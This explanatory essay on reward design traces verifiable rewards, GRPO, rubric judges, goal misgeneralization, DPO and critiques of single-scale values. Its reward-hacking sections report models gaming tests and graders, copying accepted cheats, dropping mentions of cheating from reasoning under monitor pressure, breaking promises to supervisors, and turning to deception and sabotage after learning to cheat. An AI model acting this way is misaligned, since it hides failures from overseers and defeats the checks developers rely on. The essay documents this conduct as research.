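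The persona account also depends on how much training follows pretraining. Networks that started with random settings have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning alone, without human games to copy, so any goal pursuit they learned did not come from characters in text. Marks and colleagues expect that far more reinforcement learning would give language models more opportunity to develop goals in this way. They had not found that the account became worse at predicting behaviour during 2025, although developers greatly increased reinforcement learning that year.

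## Automatically checked rewards in reasoning models

In 2025 developers applied much of their reinforcement learning to reasoning models, which are language models that write out long working before they answer. Programs often supplied the rewards, by comparing the model's answer to a maths problem with the correct one or by running tests on its code. Researchers call these verifiable rewards, and *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) credits them with driving the recent progress of reasoning models. People were again writing objectives in code, less than a decade after alignment researchers had come to expect that machines would learn them.

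### Replacing the reward model with a check

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They kept the usual RLHF set-up, including the KL penalty, but replaced the reward model with a function that checks whether an answer is correct. An answer gets a reward of 10 if it passes the check and 0 if it doesn't.

The training used about 30,000 prompts of three kinds: school arithmetic problems, harder maths problems, and instructions with a condition that a program can check, such as a minimum length. For the arithmetic problems, the reward function compares the last number in the model's response with the correct answer. It ignores the working, so a model that makes two mistakes that cancel out still earns the reward of 10.

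The gains were modest. An 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on the arithmetic test and from 42.0% to 43.7% on the harder one, while its average score on safety tests fell from 87.2 to 85.5. A 70-billion-parameter model did not improve on arithmetic, where it already scored 93.5%. Lambert and colleagues also tried adding a reward model's score to the checked reward, but this worked less well than the checked reward alone. They acknowledged that others had already trained models on checked maths answers. Their contribution was to apply the method to several skills, as the last stage in training a general assistant.

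Two months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek relied on such rewards much more heavily. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which *Nature* published that September, described R1-Zero. The researchers started from a pretrained model and gave it no demonstrations of how an assistant should answer. It earned one reward for a correct answer and another for following a format that placed its reasoning between two markers. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of 16 answers to each question.

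The training ran for 10,400 steps. Each step produced 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. Marking one a minute without a break would take a person about ten years. A reward model could have marked them, but the researchers had found that neural reward models were vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale training. Retraining the reward model to correct this would have taken more computing power and complicated the process.

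In 2018 Leike's team argued for learning rewards from people, in part because agents can game hand-written ones. DeepSeek later cited the same problem with learned rewards as a reason to write rewards by hand. Both arguments can be right, because they concern different tasks. Nobody has an exact rule for a good summary, so a learned reward may be the best available. But it is easy to write an exact rule that checks whether an answer equals 204, and such a rule is much harder for a model to exploit than a neural network's score.

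### One step of the algorithm

DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that scores each answer against other answers to the same question. Each correct answer gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one gets 0, so if the model writes eight answers and two are correct, the mean reward is 0.25.

The algorithm then measures how spread out the rewards are. The correct answers are 0.75 above the mean and the wrong ones 0.25 below it, so the standard deviation is

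√((2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8) = 0.433

An answer's advantage is its reward minus the mean reward, divided by the standard deviation. Each correct answer gets 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Training makes correct answers more likely and wrong ones less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Every word of an answer gets the same advantage, so training also reinforces any bad steps in a correct answer.

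| Correct answers out of 8 | Mean reward | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

A rare success or a rare failure therefore has a large effect. If all eight answers are correct, or all are wrong, none is better than the others and the model learns nothing from the reward. Training therefore requires questions that the model sometimes gets right, and which questions those are depends on what it has already learned. Guo and colleagues noted that the pretraining data contained a great deal of mathematics and code, which let the model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

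An older algorithm, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, estimates the expected reward with a second network, typically about as large as the model itself. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory and computing. It also limits how far one batch of answers can move the model and applies a small KL penalty for moving away from a reference model. But DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version of the trained model every 400 steps, so over a long run the trained model could move far from where it began.

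### What people wrote by hand

For R1-Zero, people chose the questions and wrote the rules that compare answers, but they did not write all of the tests. For some of the programming problems, an earlier DeepSeek model wrote programs to generate test cases, and the researchers kept the test cases that correct solutions passed and that exposed faults in incorrect ones.

The reward rule for a maths problem defines success on that problem. It doesn't cover broader human values such as honesty, or whether anyone should want the problem solved. Even within maths, DeepSeek left proofs out of the training because it was hard to determine whether they were correct. Automatically checked rewards revived hand-written objectives in the sense that people wrote the reward rules, but nobody had gone back to writing down human values as a formula.

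R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, since nothing in its reward rules discouraged this. For the finished model, R1, the researchers added another hand-written reward, equal to the proportion of words in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward slightly reduced performance, but they kept it because people prefer readable answers.

For general requests, DeepSeek went back to learned rewards. It trained one reward model to judge helpfulness, using 66,000 pairs of answers in which an AI model had picked the better one. It trained another to judge safety, using 106,000 examples labelled safe or unsafe. In R1's final stage of reinforcement learning, the researchers used these models for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because training with them for longer could lead to reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while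 the model got worse at programming contests.

Even this short period appears to have helped. During the final stage, R1's score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 on one test of general answers and from 75.6 to 92.3 on another, while its math results barely changed. AI judges scored both general tests, so some of the gain could reflect preferences they share with the reward model.

### Rubrics and AI judges

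Many tasks have neither an answer key nor a set of tests. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026), a study of automatic essay marking, argues that a single right-or-wrong rule is too coarse for judging essay feedback, and that people's preferences are highly subjective and can lead to reward hacking. The study adopts Rubrics as Rewards, a 2025 method in which a language model decides whether an answer meets each weighted criterion in a rubric.

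*Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026) gives each rubric criterion a weight of 1.0, 0.6 or 0.3, depending on how serious it would be to miss it. If a rubric has one criterion of each weight and an answer misses only the middle one, the reward is 1.3 / 1.9, or about 0.68. Penalties for mistakes can lower the reward, but not below zero.

These rewards can improve a model. *RubricArmor* (2026) trained three small models on 2,000 user requests with AI-written rubrics, and all three improved on two tests of general answers. But models commonly raise their scores by writing longer answers with more formatting, so researchers often add a rule in code to discourage this. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), for example, the penalty grows linearly from zero at 4,096 tokens to 0.5 at the limit of 8,192.

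A judge's error rate is a poor guide to how much harm its errors will do. Suppose two judges each accept 1% of wrong answers. One accepts them at random, so the model can't learn which wrong answers will pass. The other accepts any answer that ends with a confident summary. Few wrong answers have one at first, but the model can learn to add one every time, and the judge will then accept nearly everything. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* describes some recent work suggesting that noisy checks may be tolerable, and other work finding that systematic errors affect training in ways an error rate does not predict.

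Published accounts only partly show which rewards the leading companies use, but they describe a mixture of automatically checked and learned rewards. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, covers coding agents whose reward comes from running tests on their final code. OpenAI still used learned rewards for style in 2026. According to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for MIRI, OpenAI had trained a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. The reward model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so the models trained with it mentioned them more often. OpenAI then used some of those models' answers to train newer models, which also began mentioning the creatures more often.

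### The "Era of Experience" and a reply

Some researchers expect rewards that don't come from human judgement to become much more important. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who proposed the reward hypothesis, made this case in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They predicted that a new generation of agents would reach superhuman ability by learning mainly from experience instead of human data.

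*Welcome to the Era of Experience* dates the start of that era to AlphaProof, according to TechRepublic's *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?* AlphaProof, a 2024 Google DeepMind system, reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It learned by interacting with a formal proving system, which is software that can check every step of a proof. Such checking removes the difficulty that had led DeepSeek to leave proofs out, as long as the proof is in a language the software can read.

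In his reply, *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes agreed that powerful AI will probably consist of reinforcement learning agents, and that these will be more like MuZero, a 2019 game-playing program, than like language models. He strongly disagreed that anyone knows, even in outline, how to make such agents follow instructions or care about human welfare. AlphaProof's success doesn't answer this objection, because software can check whether a proof is valid but not whether an agent cares about human welfare.

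In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes predicted that specification gaming would return as a serious, unsolved problem because reinforcement learning's reward functions are written in code rather than natural language. Rubrics weaken this argument, since a language model can now apply a reward written in English, but they don't refute it, because an agent can learn to exploit the model judging it. DeepSeek's experience also suggests that a reward written in code is sometimes harder to exploit than a language model judge, at least when the task has a single correct answer. Software tests are easier to exploit, because a few tests can't cover everything a program is supposed to do.

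### How often models game the checks

In June 2025 the evaluation group METR reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that models were exploiting bugs in its scoring code, or interfering with the set-up of a task, to get impossibly high scores. The models were not confused about what users wanted. When asked, they disavowed such strategies. A table that Rogero reproduces from METR's report shows how little different instructions helped in one test:

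| Added instruction | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures cheating more directly by altering coding tasks so that a model can pass the tests only by cheating. Frontier models cheated frequently, and stronger models generally did so more often. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) instead plants a weakness in each of 89 realistic coding environments, so that software can detect when an agent exploits it.

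Such tests show that reasoning models cheat, but they don't show whether the models' training is responsible. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, the second model was the first with more training, including reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The researchers tested the models in eight situations. In one, a model had to summarize several articles, but one file was empty and the scoring program checked only the format of the summaries. A model counted as gaming the task if it invented a summary without mentioning that the article was missing.

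The second model in each of the four pairs gamed its tasks more often than the first, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. On average, the rate rose by 301% in coding tasks and by 43% in the others. Coding was a large part of the training, so the models may have learned to game tasks there.

Other factors explain some of the increase. The earlier models struggled with the more complicated tasks, and a model can't game a task it can't make progress on. Several of the later models had also received other kinds of training. Still, the increase was large enough, and consistent enough across pairs, to suggest that this kind of training makes gaming more common.

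Agents have also found ways around the tests that people use to compare models. Rogero describes a June 2026 study by Cursor, a company that makes coding software, in which an AI auditor reviewed 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on a set of programming problems. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the agent had looked up a known solution instead of working one out. In the most serious case, in July, OpenAI's models were apparently trying to cheat on their tests when they carried out cyberattacks on several organizations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and benchmarks.

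More capable models do not always cheat more. Rogero cites one benchmark on which more capable models gamed the tests less, and reports that Claude models were an exception to the trend in *ImpossibleBench*. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found the lowest rates of cheating in Claude models and the highest in Grok 4. The differences between developers suggest that training methods matter as well as ability.

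### Wider effects of cheating

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that learning to cheat on programming tasks, a form of reward hacking, sharply increased a model's other bad behaviour, including deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. According to Rogero's summary, training on human feedback then removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. The effect resembles the broad misalignment that follows training on insecure code, but here the bad examples came from the model's own successful attempts to earn reward, so developers could cause it by accident.

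Rogero describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems. They trained versions of OpenAI's o3 to believe that users wanted something different from what the grading program rewarded, to see which the model would favour. It strongly favoured the grader, and more so as its original training progressed. This is evidence against a broad reading of Turner's argument that trained models do not pursue reward, although a model can learn to look for whatever a grader scores highly without caring about the reward itself.

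Cheating can also spread without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six frontier models. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The agent could submit correct code and fail, report the fault, or break an explicit rule by writing code to satisfy the faulty test.

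When working alone, 7% of agents broke the rule. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% did so after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. The instructions also had an effect. When they included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 when the sentence was missing and the team's record was empty.

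Vaid then connected 256 agents in a network where each could see the code of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The evidence on whether cheating persists is mixed. In a separate experiment, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those who began with an empty record. But in the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem.

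An agent that sees an accepted cheat learns what the system tolerates, but it also sees working code for a test that honest code can't pass. Vaid found that agents copied accepted cheats far more often than rejected ones but still copied many rejected ones, which suggests that both matter. The experiments used only programming problems with a faulty test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. Susceptibility also varied between models, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat.

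### Attempts to prevent it

The most direct remedy is to fix the check. The Qwen team removed known leaks from its coding environments, such as information that gave away the solution, but found that as agents improved, they could still discover unanticipated shortcuts. It therefore added a monitor that examines how an agent obtained its information and corrects the reward when a success looks suspicious. According to Rogero, such monitoring reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it.

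Developers can also monitor a model's written reasoning, where the model sometimes openly states a plan to cheat. Monitoring works best when it does not affect the reward. In an OpenAI study from March 2025 that both Rogero and Vaid describe, researchers penalized models whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in their reasoning. This made the monitor part of the objective. Under strong optimization, the models learned to satisfy it by no longer writing about cheating, but they kept cheating.

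Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found two other remedies that substantially reduced gaming but did not end it: giving a model the honest option of abandoning an impossible task, and telling it not to exploit a particular feature of its environment. In Vaid's teams of agents, a planted cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected. After one warning from an honest agent, 12 cheated, and after two, only 2 did. Warnings were much less effective once the record had marked the cheat as accepted, and 82% of agents still cheated. Even when an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, 59 of 172 agents who saw them in the record went on to cheat.

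Anthropic was more successful at limiting the wider damage than at preventing the cheating. It used inoculation prompting, which in this case meant telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable. Rogero reports that later work has found gaps in this protection, and that Anthropic's researchers recommend it only alongside other safeguards.

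## Assumptions the learned approach inherited from the written one

Every approach since 2001 has left people something to write by hand, but what they write has changed:

| Case | What carries the objective | Where the evidence comes from | What optimizes it | What people still write by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals of 2001 | A happiness recognizer (Hibbard) or a revisable description of Friendliness (Yudkowsky) | Faces and voices, or programmers' statements | A reinforcement learner, or a planner | The choice of happiness, or the link between statements and Friendliness |
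| Complexity of value and extrapolated volition | Whatever people would want on reflection | People's minds | A very capable AI | The procedure for working it out |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | An inferred reward function | Behaviour | A planner or a trained policy | The features and a theory of human error |
| Formal value learners | A weighted pool of utility functions | The agent's history | An ideal planner | The pool and the rule for evidence |
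| Agendas of 2015 and 2016 | A learned rating of outcomes, or a reward that people seldom check | Labelled outcomes and occasional inspections | A planner or a trained policy | Limits on side effects and on how hard the system optimizes |
| Boat race | The game's score | None from people | Reinforcement learning | The whole score |
| Comparisons of 2017 | A reward model | Choices between clips | Reinforcement learning | Instructions to contractors |
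| Reward modeling and InstructGPT | A reward model | Demonstrations and ranked answers | Reinforcement learning | Instructions to labellers and the KL penalty |
| Imitation of text | The network's model of a character | Human writing | Training to predict text, then further training | Principles and some of the training documents |
| Verifiable rewards | A checking program | Answer keys and tests | Reinforcement learning | The checking rules |

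Researchers moved the hand-written part from code into English instructions, and then partly back into code. They replaced the written goal with a learned one but changed much less about what a system does with its goal. In most of these cases, the system first acquires a representation of what people want and then acts to maximize it, which can be called the learn-then-maximize picture.

The learned approach assumes that a trained system pursues its training reward, that its objective is separate from its behaviour, that people's values fit on a single scale, and that learning produces a maximizer. Some authors, including Shah, stated such assumptions openly, but for years few experiments tested any of them.

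### Reward and what a trained system pursues

Leike's team wrote in 2018 that people who understood the reward function would know what the agent was optimizing for, although their plan also listed a possible gap between reward and behaviour. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) described one way such a gap could arise.

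Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches through options for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. A training algorithm is an optimizer, because it searches through possible settings of a neural network. Many of the networks it finds are like bottle caps, but some might carry out a search of their own, for instance by comparing plans. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer. Nobody specifies its internal objective, which is one that happened to produce good results in training.

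Suppose an agent earns 1 for reaching a door in a maze, and every door in training is red. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things earn the same reward. If the doors are later blue and the mazes contain other red objects, the second agent will skilfully navigate to the wrong place. Hubinger and colleagues therefore split alignment into two problems. Outer alignment means giving the training algorithm the right objective, and inner alignment means getting a mesa-optimizer to have that same objective. They had no experiments, and their main illustration was evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced people who sometimes choose not to have children. They warned that this analogy would not hold up under close scrutiny.

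In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which it starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't memorize them, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

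Unlike the boat agent, which earned a great deal of a wrong reward, the CoinRun agent had the right reward but failed to earn it once the coin had moved. Learning the reward from people would not have helped, because anyone comparing clips from the training levels would also have preferred the agent that ran to the right. However, the agent was far more likely to go for the coin in the test when 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that placing coins throughout the last fifth of each training level was enough to teach the agent to collect coins anywhere.

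Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in other tasks. An agent trained to reach a yellow line then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it went to the gem 89% of the time. Another agent was rewarded for opening chests with keys, in mazes where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it collected all of them before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

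The CoinRun agent had two parts, one that chose moves and one that predicted future reward. The predictions were highest next to the end wall, whether or not there was a coin. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. One part assigned high value to the wall and the other moved the agent right, so it is hard to identify a single objective for the trained agent. Langosco and colleagues point out that they did not demonstrate a mesa-optimizer, since an agent can run to the right without searching for anything, so their result refutes the general assumption but does not confirm Hubinger's explanation.

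In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner considered a different possibility, that a trained agent will care about reward itself. He called an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can't have both. Many people expected reinforcement learning to produce such agents because it selects for high reward. Turner replied that it selects equally for everything that occurs alongside reward. If a robot always puts trash away in a blue room, training favours the goals "make the trash disappear" and "be near a blue wall" as much as "get reward". Textbook theorems guarantee that some algorithms eventually maximize reward, but Turner argued that the theorems don't apply to real agents, which can't safely try every action. He concluded that researchers should stop looking for objectives that would be safe to maximize and instead study what training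 produces inside the agent.

Christiano replied that once a system understands the world well, it will usually get more reward by choosing whatever leads to reward than by trying to complete the task, so training will tend to favour the first approach. Another reply, in the forum discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024), gives an example in which simple training produces an agent that tracks reward. A network chooses between two levers, and the left one gives a reward more often. A network without memory learns to pull the left lever, and keeps pulling the left one if the two are swapped after training ends. A network that can see its recent rewards, and has experienced many swaps in training, changes levers after a few failures with no further training.

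A made-up example shows why the agent would wait before switching levers. Suppose the better lever pays out 70% of the time and the worse one 30%, and there is a 1 in 50 chance that someone has just swapped them. Each failure multiplies the odds of a swap by 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3. The chance of a swap is 38% after four failures in a row and 59% after five, so the agent should switch after the fifth. The training algorithm only strengthened well-rewarded behaviour, but the best behaviour it could find was to work out which lever paid out more often.

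By 2025 reward hacking was common in language models, and people asked Turner whether this disproved his 2022 claim that reward is not the optimization target. He answered in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025) that models were finding unintended ways to complete tasks, such as writing the expected test results into their code, and were not trying to raise the reward number for its own sake. He cited an Anthropic experiment in which Claude altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. But he thought reward optimization was more likely than he had in 2022. He had argued then that an agent couldn't start out seeking reward because it wouldn't yet know what reward was, but language models know this from pretraining.

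Some readers gave the distinction less weight than Turner did. One wrote that models like o3 seem to pursue "solving the task" in a sense closer to what the reward measures than to what people intend. Another noted that a deployed model usually has no reward signal to tamper with, so the two kinds of agent might behave much the same.

The experiment on o3 by OpenAI and Apollo Research provides the most direct evidence. A model that follows its developers' intentions and one that follows its grader behave identically whenever the developers and grader agree, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Telling a model that the two disagree is unreliable, because it may not believe this or may suspect a test. The researchers instead trained two copies of each model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader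 that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then had a programming task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to its supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
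|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it believed the grader wanted. The researchers saw the same trend, though not on every task, in trivial choices of programming style, such as whether to use double quotation marks. The models' preferences between authorities other than the grader changed less. Deliberately training a model to reward hack also increased the grader's influence. In one open model, the grader's influence on a style choice rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

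These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the figures don't describe the released model. The invented documents probably also made honesty more prominent in general, since the early version broke its promise less often after reading either set. Højmark and colleagues did not try to distinguish a model that values the grader's approval from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal. Researchers can't tell the two apart from a model's own words either. In an example OpenAI published, a model planning how to pass a test used "reward", "grade" and "score" almost interchangeably.

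Researchers therefore can't assume that a trained system will always pursue its training reward. Heavy reinforcement learning can make a language model follow its grader, but that doesn't make reward a reliable way to convey what people want. A model that follows the grader will also follow the grader's mistakes, and nobody knows what it will do when it predicts that its output won't be graded.

### An objective inside the policy

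Leike's team had hoped people could inspect the reward model separately from the policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a language model can learn from the same human comparisons without a separate reward model.

Their method starts from InstructGPT's objective, a reward minus a KL penalty. For any reward r, the best possible policy is

p_new = p_old × e^(r/β) / Z

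where p_old and p_new are the probabilities that the original and new models give to an answer, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the original model is equally likely to give either of two answers, their rewards are 0.1 and 0, and β is 0.1. The first answer's probability is multiplied by e¹, or 2.72, and the second's by e⁰, or 1. After dividing by Z, the new model gives the first answer 73% of the time and the second 27%.

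The same formula can be solved for the reward:

r = β log(p_new / p_old) + β log Z

In the example, the first term is 0.1 × log(0.73 / 0.5) = 0.038 for the first answer and 0.1 × log(0.27 / 0.5) = −0.062 for the second. The difference is 0.1, the same as between the original rewards. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only this difference, and the term with Z cancels out of it because it is the same for both answers. The training algorithm can therefore adjust the policy directly until the policy's probabilities predict people's choices. It makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely, with larger changes for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order.

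In tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, the method worked at least as well as standard RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarizing and answering in dialogue. It is also much simpler, because it doesn't require training a reward model or generating new answers during training.

Rafailov and colleagues describe the result of direct preference optimization as a network that represents both the language model and the reward. Researchers can still calculate the reward for an answer, but only by comparing the trained model with the original. They have no separate reward model to examine before training the policy, or to freeze or reuse with a more capable agent. A separate reward model also provides a warning sign, since its scores can rise sharply while people's ratings of the answers fall. With direct preference optimization, a high score means only that the model has become more likely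 to give that answer, so the score can't serve as an independent check on the behaviour.

Losing a separate objective may matter little in practice. A reward model is usually a large neural network itself, and researchers found the flaws in such models mostly by watching policies exploit them, not by looking inside. Keeping the objective separate made it easier to test, but it still wasn't easy to read. A program that checks a maths answer is both separate and readable, but it specifies only that the answer be correct.

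The objective doesn't have to be a separate object, so alignment researchers can't count on having one to inspect. But direct preference optimization keeps the mathematics of the older approach. It assumes that a hidden numerical reward explains people's choices, and it is designed to find the policy that maximizes this reward minus a penalty.

### One scale for everything people value

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues criticize this assumption across the whole field. They call the usual approach "preferentist" and divide it into four claims: people roughly maximize a utility function, rational agents maximize expected utility, an AI aligned with one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and one aligned with many people should satisfy their combined preferences. They find the first claim in inverse reinforcement learning, RLHF and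 direct preference optimization.

One objection in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* is that people can't always compare the things they value. Someone may be unable to choose between a job abroad and staying near an ailing parent. If a single scale described their values, the two options would have to be equal, and a slightly larger salary would settle the matter, but often it doesn't. Separate scores for work and family describe this person better, because each option is better on one of them. The paper recommends being open to other ways of describing goals.

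Some goals also involve increasing one thing while limiting another. Bowling and colleagues discuss such goals, along with attitudes to risk, as common challenges to the reward hypothesis. Suppose a delivery robot can work fast, delivering 10 parcels a day and breaking 3, or slowly, delivering 6 and breaking 1. Its owner wants as many deliveries as possible with no more than 2 breakages a day on average, so the robot should work fast every other day, for an average of 8 deliveries. If the owner instead gives the robot one point per delivery and subtracts w points per broken parcel, a fast day scores 10 − 3w and a slow day scores 6 − w. The robot should then always work fast if w is below 2, and always work slowly if w is above 2. At exactly 2, every mixture of fast and slow days averages 4 points a day, so no value of w makes alternating score higher than every other schedule.

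Combining people's judgments loses more information. If 60% of labellers are certain that one answer is better and 40% are certain of the opposite, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the first answer a reward about 0.41 higher. It would give the same difference if every labeller slightly preferred the first answer and chose it 60% of the time. The difference in reward doesn't show whether labellers disagree about what is good or are all unsure.

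Both written and learned rewards often mix people's goals with their beliefs about how to achieve them, a further weakness that Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy describe in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. For example, the Atari annotators who favoured clips of an agent heading in a promising direction were rewarding a means to the goal, and the agent got stuck repeating it.

The main defence of using a single number is that it is practical. David Silver, Richard Sutton and two colleagues argued in 2021 that maximizing reward could be enough to produce intelligence. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), which disputes their case, quotes their point that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time and different attitudes to risk. They preferred this general method to special ones for problems with several objectives. Even *Three Dogmas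 of Reinforcement Learning* credits the reward hypothesis with starting a research programme that produced many of the field's best-known results. A training algorithm must also select which answers in each batch to make more likely, and a single score is a convenient way to do so.

This defence and the criticism are partly compatible. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learned rewards for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against one another. For a general assistant, they propose meeting the standards of a good assistant, as agreed on by the people it affects. Anthropic's constitution for Claude is closer to this than a reward based on contractors' preferences is, because it describes a role and gives reasons. But when a model compares answers using written principles and its choices train a reward model, the reward model still gives each answer a single number.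 A rubric's total is also a single number, so good advice can offset an invented dose in the score.

Researchers still use a single scale of value as an engineering method, and helpful chatbots show that it can work well enough for ordinary requests. It has little support as a theory of what people value. Researchers have not tested how much is lost by using it for a system with wide responsibilities, because the usual tests also reduce people's judgements to a score or a win rate.

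### Alternatives to maximizing

Christiano questioned the maximizing step of the learn-then-maximize approach in *Approval-directed agents* (2014), three years before the comparison experiments. A goal-directed agent predicts the results of its actions and chooses the one that best serves its goal. Christiano's alternative estimates how highly its overseer would rate each action after long consideration, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. The overseer might approve of an action because of its results, but the agent has no goal of its own to bring those results about.

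Suppose flattering the overseer would lower an agent's rating today by 2 but raise each of its next ten ratings by 1. An agent that maximizes total ratings would flatter the overseer, for a net gain of 8. An approval-directed agent wouldn't, because it compares only the ratings of today's actions. It also wouldn't disable its off switch unless it expected the overseer to approve. The TAMER system for playing Tetris had already worked in a similar way.

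An approval-directed agent still picks whatever scores highest, so it might choose an action that looks good to the overseer but isn't. Its foresight also depends on the overseer's. Christiano hoped to overcome this by letting the overseer use other agents for help, an idea he later developed into amplification.

Shah's sequence of essays on value learning, published in 2018 and 2019, began with the search for a true human utility function and then turned to whether an AI needed one. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), he showed that describing a system as maximizing expected utility means little. A robot that only twitches, for example, maximizes a utility function that gives 1 to histories in which it twitches at every step and 0 to all others. A similar function can be constructed for any behaviour, and Hubinger and colleagues make the same point about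 bottle caps. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem therefore can't show that an advanced AI will pursue goals in the world, unless one also assumes that its utility function is about something simpler than its own actions.

Shah thought people might well build systems that pursue goals, because such systems are useful to people who have goals. But this is a prediction about what people will choose to build, and they could choose differently. He listed approval-directed agents among the alternatives.

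Omohundro argued that competitors would exploit any agent with inconsistent preferences, which gives the agent a reason to become a maximizer. An agent that merely can't compare some options can avoid being exploited if it never accepts a worse version of an option it has already turned down. Under that rule, someone torn between the job and the parent can choose either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise argue that rational agents need not maximize expected utility, and suggest building tool-like systems whose preferences are consistent only within a particular task.

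The assumption has failed as a claim about what must happen. Pretrained language models predict text without maximizing anything in the world, and, on the persona account, an assistant behaves well largely because it plays a well-behaved character. InstructGPT's training was also closer to Christiano's proposal than to the maximizers in the formal models, because it scored one answer at a time without accounting for what happened next.

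It is still unknown whether advanced AI systems will be maximizers. Coding agents now take many steps before a program tests the result, so their training rewards whatever sequence of actions leads to a good score. No experiment has yet shown whether a non-maximizer can match a maximizer on long, difficult tasks, or whether it would remain a non-maximizer under continued training.
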